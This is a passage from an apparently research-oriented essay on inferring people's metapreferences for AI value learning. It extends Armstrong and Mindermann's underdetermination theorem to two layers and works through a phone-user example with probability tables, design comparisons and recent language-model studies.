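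These participants had agreed to take part, the systems had been told to persuade them, and the attitudes were about public policy. Nobody measured metapreferences, which could be harder to move. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that, five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, they found no detectable effect on a new donation.

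The fading helps somewhat in choosing T, the time at which the person is asked whether they reflectively endorse a change. A user is still under most of a conversation's influence right after it ends, but mostly free of it ten months later. However, these people stopped after at most a few conversations with the systems, whereas the phone user will talk to the assistant again tomorrow.

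## Whether a second layer removes the underdetermination

A value-learning system has to infer a person's metapreferences whether it uses them as weights, feedback or limits. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that no one can infer even a single layer of preferences from behaviour without normative assumptions. Their theorem covers one reward function. The extension to two layers below reuses their steps but is not their result, and the later calculations about the phone user are not from the literature either.

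### The theorem with two layers

Describe a person by an object-level reward function R, a metapreference M and a planner p. M gives every possible reward function a number for how far the person approves of having it. The planner takes R and M together and returns a policy, so an account of the person fits their policy π if

p(R, M) = π.

For the phone user, R might reward watching videos at midnight, while M gives a low score to every reward function that does so. The planner has to account for behavior that follows R at night and M in the morning.

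Now take the planner that returns π whatever it receives. It fits with every R and every M, so behaviour rules out no metapreference, just as it ruled out no reward function. A more believable rival comes from reversing the metapreference alone. Define p′ as the planner that treats any M as p would treat its negative, so that p′(R, M) = p(R, −M). Then

p′(R, −M) = p(R, M) = π.

The person likes and does the same things in both accounts, but in one they approve of the desire that they disown in the other. Reversing R works the same way, which gives four accounts of the phone user.

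| Videos | Wanting videos | How the planner explains the record |
|---|---|---|
| Liked | Disowned | The craving wins at night, and the morning request expresses disapproval of it |
| Liked | Endorsed | The user does as they please at night, and asks for a lock because sensible people do |
| Disliked | Disowned | The user scrolls out of habit, and asks for help to stop |
| Disliked | Endorsed | The user would like to share their friends' taste, tries every night and gives up every morning |

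Reversing signs turns one flat account into two, one account with two layers into four, and one with n layers into 2ⁿ. The flat accounts remain possible too, because each becomes a layered account if the planner ignores the metapreference M. The second layer therefore adds candidates and removes none. A preference for simple accounts doesn't help, because reversing M takes only two minus signs, one in M and one in the planner, and the constant planner with both layers left blank is still among the simplest accounts.

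*Preferences and biases, the information argument* restates the original result in terms of information. A person's biases and preferences together contain more information than their full policy, so the normative assumptions have to supply the difference. Metapreferences must also be inferred from that same policy, so the assumptions have to supply even more.

Finding both layers would still not determine what the assistant should do. In the invented weights used earlier for Armstrong's synthesis, sleep has a weight of 4 and scrolling 6. If the user disowns the craving to scroll, its weight might fall to 3, and the assistant should then lock the app. If the user endorses the craving, its weight might rise to 9, and the assistant should open the app. But if the designers don't let metapreferences change the weights, the assistant should open the app in both cases.

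### Asking the person

Asking the phone user whether they endorse the craving does not remove the underdetermination, because the answer is part of the user's policy, which the theorem already takes as given. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) extends the point to psychology papers, Wikipedia and fiction. Adding these texts, or everyone else's policies, to the data does not help, because one of the simplest explanations of a person's behaviour is still that they are always rational and that all this text consists of "speech acts", which, like a dishonest politician's speech, nobody should take literally.

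To use an answer as evidence, a learner has to know how often such answers are right. Suppose it gives even odds that the phone user disowns the craving, and the user says that they do. If such reports are right 80% of the time, the probability becomes

0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

Now suppose the learner assigns equal probability to accuracies of 80% and 20%. The probability of n reports of disowning is ½(0.8ⁿ + 0.2ⁿ) if the user disowns the craving and ½(0.2ⁿ + 0.8ⁿ) if they endorse it. These are equal for every n, so the learner's probability that the user disowns the craving stays at 0.5 however many reports agree. The last column of the table covers a learner that assigns 90% probability to an accuracy of 80%.

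| Agreeing reports | Accuracy of 80% | 80% or 20%, equally likely | 80% with 90% confidence, otherwise 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.999 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

For the learner in the middle column, ten agreeing reports make the odds more than a million to one that the user either disowns the craving and usually reports correctly, or endorses it and usually reports wrongly. These are M and −M again, each with its own planner. The learner in the last column never becomes more confident about the metapreference than it was about the reports.

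The assumption that links reports to preferences is therefore what helps, and a comparable assumption would help a flat learner too. If its designers built in the assumption that people's morning requests are right four times in five, it would soon infer that the phone user is better off asleep.

The calculation treats a report as evidence of a separate fact, but reports can have other roles. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for the human judgements that shape language models: they can extend the designers' own judgements, provide evidence, or carry authority. If the phone user has authority over what they endorse, what they say is correct by definition, and one report settles M. But if they say at midnight that they have come to love being someone who watches videos, that also settles M, and the assistant may not attribute the change to tiredness.

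### Comparing approval with action

A comment on Armstrong's 2020 post proposes learning from actions and approval together. It assumes that the same preferences and beliefs lie behind both, so that any difference between what people do and what they approve of comes from bias. Write v for the real difference in value between videos and sleep, and b₁ and b₂ for the biases:

actions = v + b₁, approval = v + b₂.

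In the phone user's 30-day record, with β fixed at 1, the night-time choices imply a preference for videos over sleep of 2.2 units. The morning requests, if they count as approval, imply a preference for sleep of the same size. The learner can conclude that the biases in actions and approval differ by b₁ − b₂ = 4.4, but v, the actual value of videos relative to sleep, could still be anything. It is −2.2 if approval is unbiased, 2.2 if actions are unbiased, and 0 if the biases are equal and opposite. Every further source of data adds another equation and another unknown bias. The commenter accepts that the learner would still need examples of what counts as a bias, but expects it to need fewer of them.

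Armstrong and Mindermann warn against simply using people's assessments of their own rationality. These assessments depend partly on the person's history and on how the issue is presented, and people have blind spots about their own biases. Suppose the phone user disowns the craving in 70% of conversations that begin with their job and in 40% of those that begin with their favourite videos. With enough conversations, a learner could estimate both figures precisely. More data would still not show which opening, or which mixture of the two, reveals the metapreference, because the difference comes from the opening rather than from noise.

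Reflection may make people's answers more stable without making them more accurate. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* cites research in which people stated their preferences more consistently after a prompt to think about trade-offs, but someone who is consistently wrong about themselves also gives stable answers. And if reflection creates the preference, there may have been no earlier fact for the person to report correctly.

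Designers could also try to change how people answer. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) reports studies of whether people can be influenced to express their preferences more as the learner's model assumes. If this works, designers can make a linking assumption true instead of searching for one that already is. This seems riskier for metapreferences, since teaching the phone user how to say what they disown could change what they disown.

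### Looking inside the head

Armstrong's answer to the theorem is to look at how people reach their decisions. He is right that the theorem doesn't cover a learner that can do this, because the learner in the theorem sees only the policy.

But the learner then needs a rule for finding R and M in a brain. For any rule that finds M, another finds −M in the same place and adjusts its account of the planner to match. Both rules fit everything a scanner could record, so the underdetermination is now in how to label the brain's contents rather than in how to interpret behaviour. In the comments on the 2020 post, a reader guessed that even a perfect model of the brain would not help without a function from the model to the person's beliefs, preferences and biases.

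Armstrong supplies the labels by assuming that the judgements of better and worse people make in their mental models are preferences. In the discussion of *Figuring out what Alice wants*, a post about a "non-human" version of the poker player, a commenter asked how to tell which models and judgements are the person's own. Someone who imagines a friend's point of view, for example, has a small model of the friend in their head that includes the friend's judgements. The commenter also thought that someone would have to decide how far reflexes embody values. Armstrong replied that he does not think reflexes embody values at all, but that people's attitudes to their own reflexes are valid metapreferences.

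The problem of ownership is worse for metapreferences, because they are judgements within a person's model of themselves. When the phone user thinks "I wish I didn't want this", they may be judging themselves or imagining how their mother would judge them. The judgement is the same in both cases, so the learner needs another rule to decide whose it is.

The commenter predicted that most neuroscientists would say they can't identify people's mental models this way and won't be able to within ten years. Armstrong conceded that he had been "a bit glib" about neuroscience. Even so, the commenter was more optimistic about this approach to value learning than about any other.

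One reason for optimism is that a good rule might be short. *"Normative assumptions" need not be complex* argues that a rule for extracting a reward function can be much simpler than the function itself. The rule only has to work on people, so its designers can build in assumptions about how people think, and the rest of the information comes from the brain. If a few such assumptions correctly described how people model themselves, they would determine the sign of M for everyone.

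### The assumption behind each design

The table compares the designs by the data they add to ordinary behaviour and the assumption that connects these data to preferences.

| Design | Extra data | Linking assumption | What is then identified | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental models | People's internal models, or reliable signs of them | Judgements of better and worse in these models are preferences | Partial preferences and metapreferences, with weights | Whose judgement a model contains, and how far metapreferences should change weights |
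| Layered feedback | Remarks about results, values and ways of learning | The starting point is good enough for later feedback to correct it | A way of interpreting the person that approves of itself | Which of several such interpretations is right |
| Elicited values | Interviews, and judgements about which value is wiser | What most people call wiser is wiser, and wisdom is transitive | A ranking of values for each context | Which desires a particular person disowns |
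| Menu choices | Rankings of menus before the person chooses from them | A preference for fewer options reveals temptation | The strength of a temptation, if the person sometimes resists | Whether the person disowns the temptation |
| Bias models | Behaviour across many tasks, sometimes with known rewards | The person has a specified bias, or plans alike in similar tasks | Rewards, and sometimes the kind of bias | Errors outside the model, and the person's view of their own wants |
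| Constraints on influence | Consent, later regret or a baseline | Approval at the chosen time, or the chosen baseline, is legitimate | Which changes a system may cause | Which time or baseline to choose, and whether the system shaped the approval |

Menu choices and bias models can give the most exact answers, but only by assuming more about how the person plans. Designs that represent endorsement, or something close to it, rely more on the judgement of the designers or the people they ask.

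Links between values could also help. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) points out that people care about far more than their actions can show. He argues that human values have a rational structure, so a machine can infer some of them from others. Suppose the phone user values sleep because it keeps them alert, and alertness because it makes them patient with their partner. A learner that knows these links can't reverse one value without reversing the others. Ten values with independent signs allow 1,024 combinations, but if links connect all ten, only two remain. The learner can then choose between those two if one value has a sign it can trust.

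The learner must already know the links, and a craving may have few. Having few links could be a sign that the craving is not really the user's own. But the same test would favour the belief that rest is laziness, which may be linked to almost everything the man in the garden thinks about work.

### People do understand one another

*Figuring out what Alice wants* builds on the fact that people infer one another's preferences, which means they must share some normative assumptions. If Alice plays poker for love rather than money, her friends will eventually find out from what she confesses to them or how she responds to Bob's flirting. An agent that wants only money could still behave exactly as a lovestruck Alice would, and the only objection to such an agent is that it doesn't fit anyone's idea of a human being. Armstrong therefore calls the problem "impossible in theory, but doable in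 practice", and suggests extracting the assumptions people already use.

The commenter objected that people's methods of interpreting one another are as hidden as their preferences. Armstrong agreed that the methods are no easier to extract, but he thinks both can be extracted, and that the methods would work for everyone once a machine had learned them. The commenter also worried that interpreters could be mistaken. If you think I value X but would conclude on reflection that I value Y, a machine that copies your present judgement will give me X. Armstrong asked what it would mean to say that I "actually" value Y. The commenter's rough answer was that I value Y if you would conclude so with plenty of time and information, a standard you cannot apply while you are still reflecting.

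People agree most on easy cases, such as whether someone is angry or too drunk to think clearly. Most would probably say that the phone user gives in to temptation. But few would side with the garden man's wish, although he disowns his desire as plainly as the phone user does. The shared assumptions that a machine extracted from people might therefore not make metapreferences decisive.

Layers do have one clear advantage: designers have to make fewer decisions. Suppose a person has 50 desires that might be lapses. The designers of a flat learner would have to decide for each one whether it counts as an error. If they instead assume that people are right four times in five about which desires to disown, they make one decision and the person supplies 50 reports, about ten of which will be wrong.

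A few trusted cases could replace the assumed figure. Suppose the designers are sure about ten of the desires, and the person's reports are right about eight of them. A learner that began with even odds between accuracies of 80% and 20% would then favour 80% by 4,096 (4⁶) to 1. The next report would move a prior of 0.5 to almost exactly 0.8.

Armstrong describes this kind of hope as the optimistic scenario. An algorithm learns what the categories mean from a few labelled examples of biases and preferences, and can then treat the psychology literature as information instead of as more behaviour. In the pessimistic scenario, biases and preferences don't form distinct categories. He argues that the anchoring bias is formally very close to a taste, and quite unlike hindsight bias or racial bias. The moral preference for purity also reuses some of the mechanisms of disgust. We could then infer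 little about an eleventh case from ten trusted ones. Someone who is right to disown their desire for cigarettes could still be wrong to disown their desire for rest.

He illustrates the difficulty with a saying credited to Herodotus, that civil strife is as much worse than a united war effort as war is worse than peace. A sensible reader asks whether the quotation is genuine, what Herodotus had lived through and how war has changed since. These questions require an understanding of what beliefs and preferences are, so an algorithm can't acquire it just by reading. More intelligence wouldn't help, just as it wouldn't help an image classifier whose labels are wrong.

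### When one answer is not needed

A learner may not need a unique account if all the remaining accounts recommend much the same action. Suppose sleep still has a weight of 4, and videos are worth 3 if the phone user disowns the craving and 9 if they endorse it. If half an hour of videos followed by a lock gives the user three-quarters of the value of each, it is worth 5.25 in the first case and 9.75 in the second. Both totals are higher than the value of sleep or videos alone, so the learner can recommend this option without knowing whether the user endorses the craving.

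| Option | Craving disowned | Craving endorsed | Craving endorsed, all signs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock all evening | 4 | 4 | −4 |
| App open all night | 3 | 9 | −9 |
| Half an hour, then the lock | 5.25 | 9.75 | −9.75 |

The compromise is best in the first two columns, so the assistant can choose it without knowing whether the user disowns the craving. The designers only have to assume that sleep and videos are both good for the user to some degree. If they allow the account in the last column, where both are bad, the compromise becomes the worst option. Achieving low regret therefore also requires a normative assumption, but a much weaker one than identifying M would require.

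This supports modest assumptions more than layers, since the assistant never used M. A metapreference matters when no compromise is available or when the choice is hard to reverse. For example, an assistant that could permanently train the phone user out of the craving would need to know whether the user wanted to lose it.

### What language models have absorbed

Language models are trained on a huge amount of text in which people admit mistakes, regret choices and argue about what somebody really wanted, so they may already contain the shared assumptions that Armstrong hoped to extract. Work from 2025 and 2026 tests parts of this idea, with mixed results.

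In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) showed pairs of life stories to GPT-5.4 and to a broadly representative sample of Americans, and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. A Marginal Revolution blog post of the same title (2026), which quotes the abstract, raises the question of whether this is "Weberian verstehen", the sociologist Max Weber's term for understanding people from within.

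Knowledge of majority taste could produce the same result. If 70% of people prefer the more popular life in every pair, two people chosen at random agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. A model that always picks the popular life agrees with a random person 70% of the time, without any information about that person. The question was also about which life people want, so the answers don't show which of their wants they endorse.

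*Mimicry without understanding* (2026) gives more reason for concern. Its first study exposed language models to people's preferences between currencies, which did not match the currencies' objective value. A model could reasonably infer that people had an unknown reason for them. The second study therefore used behaviour that clearly reveals no relevant preference, much as choosing two dollars over one yen doesn't show that someone likes dollars.

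The paper argues that models copy people even when studies explicitly describe the behaviour as a bias, and suggests that such studies may make models more likely to show that bias. This resembles Armstrong's pessimistic scenario, in which an algorithm given a psychology paper treats it only as more human behaviour to predict. The Deep Value Benchmark also suggests that models don't favour deeper values by default.

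Other work examines whether models hold on to a person's goals under pressure. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) includes a rubric for classifying a model's replies over several rounds of conversation. A reply counts as giving way if, for example, the model plays down what the user's long-term goal requires or stops pushing for necessary but difficult actions.

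The rubric labels in advance which wish is the goal and which is only an immediate preference, so it can't test whether a model would have worked this out. It also rewards siding with the goal. If the man in the garden gave hard work as his long-term goal and a quiet Sunday as his immediate preference, the rubric would count a model that stopped nagging him as having given in.

According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), it is still an open question how systems should treat patterns that users show but might not endorse on reflection. Its example is a student who keeps asking for direct answers when hints would teach them more. The paper adds that the field lacks real-world benchmarks for personalisation over long periods, which a test of endorsement would need.

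A model that learned every human judgement about error and endorsement would still learn conflicting ones. Human writing also includes the belief that rest is laziness, with centuries of arguments for it. Designers would still have to choose whose judgements the model should apply, and to whom.

### Where the levels stop

A person can also disown a metapreference, so an account could include a third layer, then a fourth, but each would double the number of rivals that differ only in sign, and every design has to stop at some layer. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* describes Armstrong's procedure as working from the top level down. The designers' default method governs that top level.

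Demski's quantilizers have no top level and stop at one of many distributions that reproduce themselves. In the moral graph, every arrow joins values of the same kind, so the arrows don't create a new level. PageRank reduces the influence of each further step by at least 15%.

The models of menus and biases stop before the second layer, at the advance plan or the undiscounted reward. *Constructive Alignment* stops at a final time T rather than at a particular layer, and its formula doesn't account for whether the person still agrees a day later.

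The stopping point matters less if higher levels make smaller corrections. In the example with weights, the phone user's disapproval lowers the weight for scrolling from 6 to 3, below the 4 for sleep. At the next level, they think they are being too hard on themselves, which raises the weight for scrolling to 4.5. Further levels bring it to 3.75 and then 4.125. The better choice alternates between locking the app and opening it, but the gap between the two weights shrinks from 1 to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, so an assistant that stops after a few levels can make only a small error.

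If each level instead undid the previous correction completely, the weight would alternate between 3 and 6 forever. The assistant would then lock or open the app depending on whether its designers stopped at an odd or even level.
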